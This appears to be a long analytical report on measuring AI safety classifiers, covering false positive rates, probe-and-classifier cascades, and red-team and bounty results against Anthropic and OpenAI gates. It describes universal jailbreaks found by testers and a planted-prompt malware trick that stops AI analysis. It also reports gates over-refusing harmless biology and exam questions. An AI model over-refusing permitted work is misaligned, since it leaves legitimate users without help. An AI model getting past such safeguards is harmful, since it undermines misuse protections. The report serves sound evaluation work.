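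A cap on the false positive rate also holds only for traffic similar to that used to set it. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on a curated collection of harmless instructions. On prompts from real users, one detector's actual rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model it guarded. A developer should therefore measure the rate again on its own traffic after setting the threshold.

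### Why accuracy and AUROC mislead

Overall accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. The gate in the worked example makes 5,005 mistakes in 10 million decisions, so it is 99.95% accurate. A gate that never stopped anything would make 100 mistakes and be 99.999% accurate. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) points out the same problem in medical screening for rare diseases, where the healthy majority dominates the accuracy figure.

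Researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious request scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

As misuse becomes rarer, a classifier's precision falls but its AUROC does not change. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that predict violent crime, gives the example of a tool with an AUROC of about 0.70. Its precision is about 70% when half the people it assesses go on to commit violence, and about 10% when 3% do.

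AUROC also averages over false positive rates that no developer would tolerate. The gate in the worked example operates at a false positive rate of 0.05%, and the part of the curve to the left of that point can contribute at most 0.0005 to the area. A classifier that caught no misuse at false positive rates up to 0.05% could still have an AUROC of almost 0.9995.

Tehabsim and colleagues found a milder form of this in practice. They tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals, on four small open models and twelve families of jailbreaks. The highest average AUROC was 0.962, for a detector on Llama 3. With a threshold set for 1% false positives, that detector caught only 17.4% of attacks on average. Despite its lower AUROC of 0.938, another detector on the same model caught 41.6%, the best result for any of the four detectors at that false positive rate.

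Small changes in the threshold could greatly change how many attacks a classifier detects. Against one family of attacks on Llama 2, recall rose from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. These figures come from academic detectors tested on published attacks, so they do not apply to the developers' own gates. But the developers' gates have to work at much lower false positive rates, since even 1% would mean about 100,000 wrongful stops a day in the worked example. A more useful report gives recall for each kind of attack at the threshold in use, with the false positive rate measured on realistic traffic.

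### A cheap screen and a stronger classifier

A classifier good enough to work at such low rates is expensive to run on every request. Anthropic's 2025 system ran one classifier on every prompt and another on every output. Sharma and colleagues report that it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype, with thresholds set to favour security, refused about 44% of traffic.

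Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor, which Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe checks every exchange while the model is writing. The probe is a simple formula that turns the model's activations, the internal numbers it produces anyway as it generates text, into a danger score. This costs almost nothing. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a stronger classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this task. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic. That would be an intolerable refusal rate, but a user whose exchange the probe escalates isn't refused unless the combined score is also too high:

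final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe gives +2 and the stronger classifier gives −3. The final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the exchange would go through if the threshold were zero. Combining the scores works better than using either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, their scores were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers.

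The worked example shows how two mediocre steps can produce a very low false positive rate. Suppose the probe escalates 99 of the 100 malicious requests and about 500,000 (5%) of the legitimate ones. If the final score then stops 96% of the escalated malicious requests and 1% of the escalated legitimate ones, the gate stops 95 malicious requests and 5,000 legitimate ones, the same totals as before. Misses add up across the two steps, however. An attack that the probe lets through never reaches the stronger classifier, so the developer has to set the probe's threshold low.

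Anthropic reports these figures for four versions, with the cost of its own implementation of the older two-classifier design set at 100.

| Version | Share reaching the stronger classifier | Relative compute cost | Refusal rate on production traffic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | No screening stage | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | No screening stage | 150 | 0.038% |
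| Small classifier, then a stronger one | About 10% | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and stronger classifier together | About 5.5% | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Most of the last saving in compute comes from the screening stage. In the third version, the small classifier ran on every exchange and used about a third as much compute as the stronger one. If the stronger classifier uses 1 unit per exchange, that version uses about 0.33 for screening plus 0.10 for escalated exchanges, or 0.43 in total. Replacing the small classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute, and escalating 5.5% of exchanges, reduces the total to about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at about 1% on the traffic of another model, Claude Opus 4. The final version also resisted human attackers best in Anthropic's own tests.

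In Google's design, Kramár and colleagues rely on the probe alone when its score is very high or very low, and use a language model only for the uncertain middle, around 8% of queries. They report fewer errors than with the probe or the language model alone, though with wide error bars. A high probe score is therefore enough to flag a request, whereas in Anthropic's design the stronger classifier contributes to every refusal.

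### Is 0.05% a false positive rate?

The research paper does not quite match either of Anthropic's descriptions of the 0.05% figure, as the refusal rate "on harmless queries" or as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%.

The 0.38% was the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. Sampling error alone could put the true increase anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.6%. The classifiers in that test looked only for chemical weapons content. The 0.05% is a share of queries rather than conversations, and the newer classifiers also cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the paper's own comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the drop was about a third. The final version refused slightly more than the two versions before it, but the differences are small and each rate comes from a separate deployment.

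Cunningham and colleagues call the 0.05% a flag rate. They measured it in a shadow deployment, a trial on live traffic, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They do not say that anyone labelled the flagged queries as harmless or harmful. A flag rate mixes right and wrong flags:

flag rate = recall × π + FPR × (1 − π)

False positives are a subset of all flags, so the false positive rate is at most the flag rate divided by (1 − π). When malicious queries are rare, this limit is about equal to the flag rate, so a flag rate of 0.05% means a false positive rate of roughly 0.05% at most. To set a lower limit, the developer also needs to know something about the base rate. If 1 query in 2,000 were malicious and the classifier made no mistakes, the flag rate would be 0.05% and the false positive rate would be zero. With the same flag rate, if at most 1 query in 10,000 were malicious, the false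 positive rate would be at least 0.04%.

Even the upper limit assumes that the gate uses the same threshold in operation as in the trial, that traffic stays similar, and that "legitimate" means the same thing throughout. The figure also excludes refusals by the model itself.

The limit also applies only to the traffic as a whole. As with Fable's flag rate, the overall figure can be low while the rate for a single profession is much higher. Sharma and colleagues found that the 2025 system's classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of users' chemistry conversations, about nine times the increase on general traffic. The false positive rate was 26% on the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

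## How often does a gate stop legitimate users?

A gate's false positive rate varies widely between groups of users, so the measured rate depends on which requests a tester collects. Testers can collect requests in several ways, each of which leaves out some legitimate users.

### Sampling real traffic

The most direct method is to take a random sample of real requests, label the legitimate ones and count how many the gate stopped. Because a good gate rarely errs on ordinary traffic, the sample has to be very large. To estimate a rate p to within a fraction r of its value, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

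n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (p × r²)

legitimate requests. For a rate of 0.05% and a margin of a fifth, n is about 190,000. The gate would wrongly stop about 96 of those requests, and the tester could conclude that the true rate is probably between 0.04% and 0.06%. A sample of 1,000 would most likely contain no mistakes at all, which is compatible with any rate up to about 0.3%.

A developer can estimate the false positive rate without labelling most requests, because every false positive is among the flagged ones. If misuse is rare, reviewers can check the hundred or so requests that the gate flagged and assume the rest are legitimate. This shortcut does not work for the miss rate, because misses are among the requests that nobody checked.

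The formula also assumes that the requests are independent, but requests from one person tend to be alike. Suppose the sample contains 20 requests from each user, and the correlation between the gate's mistakes on any two requests from the same user is 0.1. The tester then needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many requests, or about 560,000. Taking one request per user avoids the problem but gives an occasional user as much weight as someone who uses the model all day.

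Anthropic used this method for Fable 5.1. It sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and used a language model to classify which sessions were purely defensive. Fable 5.1's gate blocked significantly fewer of those sessions than Fable 5's, but more than the gates on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. These are the developer's own results, and users of the older models may make different requests from Fable users.

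Using a model as the grader makes it practical to label large samples, but a few wrong labels can badly distort the estimate when the false positive rate is low. Suppose a grader labels 10,000 sessions as defensive, but 100 of them are really attacks that the gate rightly stopped. If the gate also stops 0.5% of the truly defensive sessions, the tester will count about 150 false positives instead of 50 and report about three times the true rate.

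Traffic logs also leave out people who have given up on a model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its safeguards. If the security engineers whom a gate stops most often move to another company's model, the measured false positive rate falls even though the classifier hasn't changed.

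### Harmless questions that look dangerous

Testers can also write harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones and count how many the gate stops. FORTRESS includes harmless versions of its hostile prompts for this purpose. Such a set needs far fewer requests than a traffic sample because it concentrates on the cases a gate is likely to get wrong. For the same reason, its result is not the rate an ordinary user would experience.

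Anthropic has a set of this kind, with harmless requests on sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of them through the API and 0.34% in the Claude app. Anthropic ran this test without the classifiers that guard the public product, so these rates include only the model's own refusals. On the same test, Fable 5 refused 0.01% through the API, although it had launched behind a gate that stopped most biology requests.

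*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test by an unnamed tester, is one of the few outside measurements of the gate itself. The tester sent Fable 5 the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---:|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
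| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, which suggests that Fable's classifiers, and not the test software, caused the blocks.

The overall figure, 43 of 120 or 36%, depends on the tester's choice of subjects. It would have been lower with more philosophy and less biology. The finding that the gate blocked school biology more often than virology is also uncertain. Even if the gate treated the two subjects alike, all four questions it let through would be in virology about 1 time in 20 by chance. But the difference between the life sciences and philosophy is too large to be due to chance.

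The 0% rate for computer security is the least informative figure in the table. It comes from only 15 questions, so the true rate could be as high as about 20%. More importantly, security engineers mostly complained about blocks on practical work, which exam questions do not resemble. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, the model-testing company Vals AI reported that Fable refused nearly 100% of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions. Two sets of harmless cybersecurity questions can therefore give rates close to 0% and 100% for the same model.

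A fixed test set also loses value once a developer has seen it, because the developer can train the classifier to pass those questions without improving it on users' actual requests.

### Staged releases and user reports

A developer can run a new classifier on live traffic without letting it block anyone, as Anthropic did for a month with its newer Constitutional Classifiers. This gives a realistic count of flags, but it doesn't show how users respond when the gate stops them, because they don't notice the trial.

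The developer can then switch the gate on for a small group of users and compare them with everyone else. It has to choose the group at random to learn about the whole user base. Early customers who volunteer are often large companies with engineers who can work around a block, so they may report fewer problems than a student or a hospital doctor would.

Anthropic instead staged Fable's biology safeguards by topic, launching the model with almost all biology queries blocked and narrowing the block later. The company says the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months. Starting with a broad block keeps misses low while the developer learns, but it stops legitimate users. It may also slow the learning, because people stop sending biology questions to a model that won't answer them.

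User reports can reveal problems that few people writing a test set would think of. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to look for interesting patterns in new configuration options for git, a program that tracks changes to code. The gate guarding Opus 4.7 at the time blocked the request as a cyber violation. Helton applied for looser safeguards and received approval a few days later.

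However, the number of user reports doesn't show how many mistakes a gate makes, because a hundred complaints could come from a hundred mistakes or a hundred thousand. People report a block only if they notice it and think reporting is worth the trouble, and a user who gets a decent answer from the fallback model may not bother. Some complaints will also come from people the gate was right to stop. The developer needs to see the request to tell whether the block was a mistake, and Anthropic gives reducing false positives as one reason for its policy, announced with Fable 5, of keeping business customers' data for 30 days.

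### Requests, sessions and people

The choice of denominator can matter as much as the method. At an illustrative false positive rate of 0.05% per request, a person who sends 200 legitimate requests has this chance of at least one wrongful stop, if the mistakes are independent:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

A gate's mistakes tend to cluster on people who work on sensitive subjects. Suppose 100,000 people each send 200 legitimate requests, and the gate wrongly blocks 10,000 of the requests. Those blocks could be spread across many people or concentrated on a few.

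| | Mistakes spread at random | Mistakes confined to 1,000 security engineers |
|---|---:|---:|
| False positive rate per request | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| People stopped at least once | About 9,500 | About 1,000 |
| Wrongful stops per affected person | About 1 | About 10 |

The gate in the second case is much worse for the engineers, because it stops 5% of everything they send, but it would look better if the developer reported the share of users affected (1% instead of 9.5%). Neither average shows the effect on the engineers, so the developer has to report the rate separately for people who do security work, biologists, and other groups whom the gate may treat differently.

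Per-session rates are even harder to interpret, because a session can be one question or a day's work by a coding agent. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of fallback, a session rate of 5% would mean about 0.26% per request. At that rate, an agent that sends 500 requests in one session would have a 72% chance of at least one fallback.

### What Fable 5's gate stopped at launch

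The best-known figure for Fable 5 is a rate of this kind. Anthropic reported that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. The figure also counts correct stops, including those by a separate classifier for distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers). Anthropic drew the generous conclusion that users in the other 95% of sessions got effectively the same performance as from Mythos 5, but a biologist's sessions would mostly have been among the 5%.

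Anthropic expected complaints from legitimate biology users and soon received them from other users too. In a June statement, it said many users had called the safeguards "overly broad" and offered this as a sign of their strength. However, complaints about false positives are weak evidence of a low miss rate, because a classifier that stops every question about cells could still miss a disguised dangerous request.

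Benchmarking companies measured the effect from outside, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects their results from before the June suspension. Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of the tasks in its general index fell back to Opus 4.8, most of them science questions. Vals AI scored Fable twice, once with Opus answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure.

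| Vals AI test | With fallback to Opus 4.8 | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

On GPQA Diamond, Fable dropped from 2nd place to 94th. If both scores come from the same set of answers, they can also be used to estimate how often the safeguards intervened. Fable refused at least about 38% of the questions, because the 37.6-point difference consists of questions that it refused and Opus answered correctly. It refused at most 44%, because it answered 55.56% correctly itself. These exam questions are harmless, so nearly all of the refusals were false positives in the ordinary sense, though Anthropic had chosen to make most of them.

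The overall index changed by only 0.2 points because few of its questions were in the blocked fields. A company choosing a model by the index would see almost no difference, but the gate would stop a university chemistry department from using the stronger model for much of its work.

The two columns also show how much a false positive's effect on a user depends on what happens after the gate flags the request. Opus 4.8 was good enough at these questions that users with fallback switched on lost little, but API customers who hadn't set up a fallback got no answer.

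The loss is harder to estimate on longer tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those where the safeguards brought in Opus. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the gap of about 5 points is not a reliable measure of the harm. The evaluators estimated that about 35% of tasks were refused, but their combined pass rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% were diverted. The two figures probably count different things.

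Testers can also miss a false positive. When Claude Code switched models, it recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. A tester who read only the answers would have credited Fable with work that Opus did and concluded that the gate had stopped nothing.

### The August retraining

On 7 August Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks across its products by about 85% in the company's own testing. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked inside and outside experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new data based on the revised document. Users should see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork, and health professionals should get more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks.

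Users cannot work out from a relative reduction alone how often the gate still stops them. For example, if the launch gate stopped 95% of biology requests, an 85% reduction would still leave about 14% of them blocked. That would be a great improvement for a medical student, but it would still be hundreds of times the 0.05% in the worked example.

Anthropic has also described the 85% figure in two ways. In August, Anthropic gave it as the fall in biology-related fallbacks generally. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, gives it as the fall in fallbacks for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two can differ considerably. If a fifth of the earlier fallbacks came from professional research, which the gate still stops, an 85% fall in the other four fifths would be only a 68% fall overall.

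In the August announcement, Anthropic gives no miss rate for the new classifier and says only that it verified the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. That description could be true even if misses had tripled, for example from 1% to 3%. Part of the reduction may therefore have come from raising the threshold, which would also increase misses. Anthropic says the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, and retraining on more detailed rules could well have that effect. To demonstrate it, the company would have to run the old and new classifiers on the same dangerous requests and publish both miss rates.

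### Fewer cyber interventions in September

Cyber users had to wait longer, and from 1 July the classifier Anthropic trained after the Amazon bypass stopped even more of their harmless work. In September, Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect an average of about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards with Fable 5.1.

The comparison is with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which seems to mean the stricter July version. Part of the improvement may therefore just reverse the July increase, and we can't tell from the 60% figure how much better Fable 5.1 is than Fable 5 was at launch.

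Another part of the fall comes from the new policy on searching source code for vulnerabilities. Allowing requests of this kind that the old gate stopped reduces the number of interventions even if the classifier is no more accurate. Anthropic does not say how much of the 60% comes from the policy and how much from better classification. Engineers who search their own code benefit either way, but those who test whether a flaw is exploitable may notice little change, since requests for penetration testing and exploit writing still go to the Opus models.

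Anthropic published a check on misses alongside its claim about false positives for the cyber classifiers, but not for the new biology classifier. It reports that Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers "fully saturate" a set of harmful cyber examples, meaning they caught essentially all of them. This makes it less likely that the company reduced interventions merely by letting more attacks through. However, the test used a fixed set of examples, and real attackers adapt.

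### False positives that attackers cause on purpose

Attackers have a reason to cause false positives, because a defender whose AI tool stops working is easier to attack. All the methods above, however, assume that false positives are accidents.

The security company ESET found an example in malware used against Ukraine, according to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*. The malware, from the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099, was a script for downloading and installing another malicious program. The attackers had added a comment, which the computer ignores when it runs the script, asking for help to make a nuclear weapon. ESET believes the comment was meant to make an AI tool stop analysing the rest of the file, and named the technique GuardBreaker. The article does not name any tool that the comment stopped.

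Anthropic lists malware analysis among the harmless uses that its cyber classifiers should allow, but the planted line concerns nuclear weapons, so a different classifier may flag it. Gates that check files as well as prompts are exposed to this trick because the attacker writes part of what the classifier reads. If the gate falls back to a weaker model, that model finishes the analysis, but if the gate refuses, the analysis stops. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* points out that where several AI agents work together, one blocked request can halt the whole job, so an attacker might need only one planted line among thousands of files. A gate that counts flags against an account could even restrict the defender.

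A classifier that ignored files would be immune to alarming lines planted in them, but attackers could then hide real requests in files. A better classifier would distinguish between a user who asks for help with a weapon and a user who asks what a file containing such a request does. To test this, a developer can take files that the gate already handles correctly, plant alarming lines in them and count how many analyses now fail. The ordinary false positive rate is almost no help in predicting the result, because such lines are very rare in normal traffic until attackers learn that they work.

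Juraj Janosik, head of AI at ESET, recommends that defenders back up AI analysis with other methods, such as running suspicious files in isolation and watching what they do. A planted comment doesn't affect those methods because it does nothing when the script runs.

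## How is a gate tested against people trying to get past it?

Legitimate users stopped by a gate usually complain, give up or settle for the weaker model's answer, while an attacker changes the request and tries again. The miss rate on a fixed set of dangerous requests is therefore a poor guide to how well the gate will stop a determined attacker.

In Anthropic's own tests, the 2025 Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. If every new attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 tries (1 − 0.956¹⁶). Real attackers can do better because they learn from their failures. When Anthropic offered a bounty for breaking the system, participants found one universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a whole class of dangerous requests.

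### Testing with old attacks

Developers often report how well a model resists attacks they already know about. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. For high-risk biology, the rates were 97.3% and 5.8%. But OpenAI acknowledges that attacker models wrote these prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly.

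Choosing prompts this way can create a gap between two equally robust models. Suppose each model fails against 10% of all attacks, and their weaknesses are unrelated. If a tester collects 1,000 prompts that beat the first model, it will refuse none of them, while the second will refuse about 900. Collecting prompts that beat the second model would reverse the result. Astra is probably more robust than Sol, but we can't tell from these figures by how much. OpenAI also ran the tests without its classifiers, so they measure only the model's own refusals.

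OpenAI has a harder test in which automated attackers read each answer and adjust their next message. The model passes only if it resists every attempt the attacker is allowed. If attempts were independent, a model that resisted 99% of them would resist all of 100 attempts only 37% of the time. Astra did better on this test than earlier models, which is more convincing than the result on old prompts.

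A count of old jailbreaks has the same weakness. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that the bug-bounty programme 0DIN found 130 previously known jailbreaks that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 that worked on Opus 4.8 and 11 that worked on Fable 5. Fable was clearly harder to break with old techniques, but attackers had not yet had time to develop new ones for it. Hall also treats 11 as a minimum because Anthropic suspended the model before 0DIN had finished testing.

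### Designing a red-team test

To learn how well a gate works against people who adapt to it, a developer has to let people attack it. This is called red-teaming. Cunningham and colleagues describe in detail how Anthropic did this for its newer Constitutional Classifiers.

Testers had to use a single strategy to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Setting the questions in advance stops testers from picking easy ones. Anthropic later replaced four of the questions and gave testers the old ones for practice, together with the scoring rules.

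Question-and-answer tests are less suitable for cyber safeguards, because an attack takes many steps. OpenAI first checks whether a jailbreak works on several prohibited examples. It then has the jailbroken model attempt longer tasks from CyberGym and ExploitBench, two collections of security problems, to see whether the model can still complete them.

The scoring rules matter because a jailbreak can make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that two jailbreaks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. A tester who counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success would count many that are useless to an attacker.

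Anthropic had a language model without safeguards answer each target question, and used its answers to write a rubric, a list of the key information a good answer contains. A jailbroken answer passed if it scored at least half as many points as the unguarded model's answer. This cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, because an answer with half the points may or may not include the one step an attacker needs.

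The result also depends on how much testers know about the gate. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, attacked OpenAI's biology safeguards, OpenAI provided its internal policies, models with some guardrails removed and the reasoning of its safety monitor. It also switched off some protections so that testers could attack one layer at a time. Testers call this partial inside knowledge grey-box access. It helps them find weaknesses faster than an outsider could, so the time they take doesn't directly show how long a criminal would need. If they fail despite this access, that is stronger evidence that the gate works than an outsider's failure would be.

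A test's result also depends on the attackers' skill and pay. Anthropic's top reward was $35,000, and it paid more for attacks that worked on more questions. However, the best attackers may not enter a public bounty. With one version of the gate, no bounty hunter got detailed enough answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version. This took them substantial effort and automated tools.

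Finally, testers should attack the full system as users will encounter it, because Anthropic found that bugs in the surrounding software can let an attacker through even when the classifier works perfectly.

### Results of Anthropic's bounties

Cunningham and colleagues tested four versions of the gate. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets passing answers to at least six of the eight questions. All the figures are Anthropic's own.

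| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Small classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Probe, then probe and stronger classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

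The first row makes the result in the last row more credible. Bounty hunters working under similar rules completely broke the oldest version, so their failure to do the same to the newest was not due only to a lack of skill.

However, the counts are too small to show how much the gate improved. If the newest version were as weak as the oldest, its testers would have found 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions between versions, and the versions guarded different Claude models.

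Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak for the newest version depends on the definition. Early in the paper, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions. The one high-risk attack on the newest version got passing answers to at least six of the eight target questions, so it arguably qualifies under that definition. They report no universal jailbreak because no attack got answers to all eight with half the detail of the unguarded model's answers.

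Government testers also had more success than you might conclude from the final row, though against earlier versions. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, attacked several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic changed the design in response.

### Fable 5

Quartz (2026) reported that, before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said the US government, the UK Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking it and Mythos 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. This is the developer's summary of other people's work, and it leaves out how the hours were divided among the testers and how close any of them came to finding one.

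At the end of June, after the dispute over the Amazon report, Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable. The company usually rates narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a single harmful behaviour, as low to moderate in severity. That rating is reasonable if an attack needs many kinds of help, but an attacker stuck on one step may need only a narrow jailbreak.

People also disagreed about what counted as breaking Fable. A researcher who claimed to have broken it sent Anthropic examples. According to SecurityWeek, the company replied that Fable had not written some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Because a fallback model can answer in Fable's place, testers need to record which model wrote each answer. They also need an agreed rubric so that the developer isn't left to judge whether its own product failed.

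Outside testing of later versions is not guaranteed. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the Institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had tested Mythos 5. Without Mythos for comparison, testers would find it harder to judge how much of Fable's ability a jailbreak had unlocked.

### OpenAI's gates

The UK Institute has repeatedly broken OpenAI's cyber safeguards. In six hours, it developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking whether the final version was better.

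The Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing that OpenAI reported at launch, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, including finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, with no apparent loss of ability. The testers had grey-box access, so a criminal would probably have needed longer. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak, but the Institute expected to find similar ones if it kept looking.

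OpenAI had also run its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). The best jailbreak it found barely reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's capability. With blocking switched off, the model scored 83.0% on CyberGym with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10% of the tasks. It solved none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, but that result applies only to this one attack. A few people at the Institute still got through within hours, so a large amount of computing time spent on automated search is weak evidence that a gate is secure.

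OpenAI reports better results for Astra. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria of unlocking prohibited behaviour and leaving the model able to do the work. OpenAI's own researchers, who could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploit development. The company added protections against them.

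The private companies may have had less information when they tested Astra than when they tested its predecessor, GPT-5.6. They could read the safety monitor's reasoning for GPT-5.6, but for Astra OpenAI mentions only feedback on what each stage of the gate had blocked. Its description of Astra's safeguard testing also mentions no jailbreak test by the AI Security Institute or CAISI. The Institute published a study of Astra in September, but it examined attacks the model carried out in simulations without authorisation, not attempts to get past the gate. The testers who broke GPT-5.6 in every round therefore do not appear to have published any results on Astra's safeguards.

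SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with safeguards on, using a fixed set of biology requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused more of the harmless requests, 4.7% compared with 1%, so part of the improvement may have come from refusing more requests of every kind.

### What does it prove if nobody succeeds?

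Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be above zero. To find the highest rate reasonably compatible with this result, a statistician looks for the rate p at which 1,000 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.3%

If none of the testers' attempts succeed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 3 divided by the number of attempts. For 1,000 attempts, that limit is 0.3%. An attacker with a 0.3% success rate who made 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. The test therefore can't rule out that an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did will almost certainly get through.

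That is the pessimistic end of the range. If the testers initially considered every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, they should now put the chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts at about 50%. A lower estimate would require good reasons from outside the test to think the gate was strong.

In practice the limit is less favourable, because attempts are not independent. In Anthropic's test of its newest classifiers, people made 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about one every 32 seconds. Many were probably small variations on the same idea, and testers learn little more from trying a bad idea 500 times than from trying it five times.

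Suppose 20 people made the 1,000 failed attempts, 50 each, and the outcomes of any two attempts by the same person had a correlation of 0.5. The attempts would then provide only as much information as about 39 independent ones, which would raise the upper limit from 0.3% to about 7%. The testers can't check the correlation from their own results, because every attempt had the same outcome.

Counting people may be better than counting attempts. If 20 people all failed, up to about 14% of similar people might succeed given the same time and access. At that rate, at least one of ten new attackers would get through 78% of the time. Real attackers may also differ from the testers. Some will be more skilled or have more time, and once one succeeds, others can copy the technique.

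The testers' choice of attacks adds to the uncertainty. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute published a case study on monitors, which are automated systems that watch AI models for bad behaviour. It found that the way evaluators select attacks can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable. The same problem could affect tests of access gates. A gate can look strong only because testers didn't try the attacks that would have got past it.

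### Measuring the cost of a break

Some jailbreak probably exists for any gate, so it is more useful to measure how much effort it takes to find one. The AI Security Institute has measured this in hours of expert work. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the Institute's researchers broke every system they tested, but that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between some models released within six months of each other. The time also varied by subject, with 5 hours needed to get help with biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference, which may refer to the same rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

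Hours of testing are easier to interpret than a success rate per attempt because they don't depend on how many variations a tester sends, but they still have to be counted consistently. The person who found the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's newest classifiers took 30 hours, while all the testers together spent 1,736 hours. The 30-hour figure shows how quickly a lucky or talented attacker could succeed. A criminal group that hires many people without knowing who will succeed would need to plan for closer to 1,736 hours.

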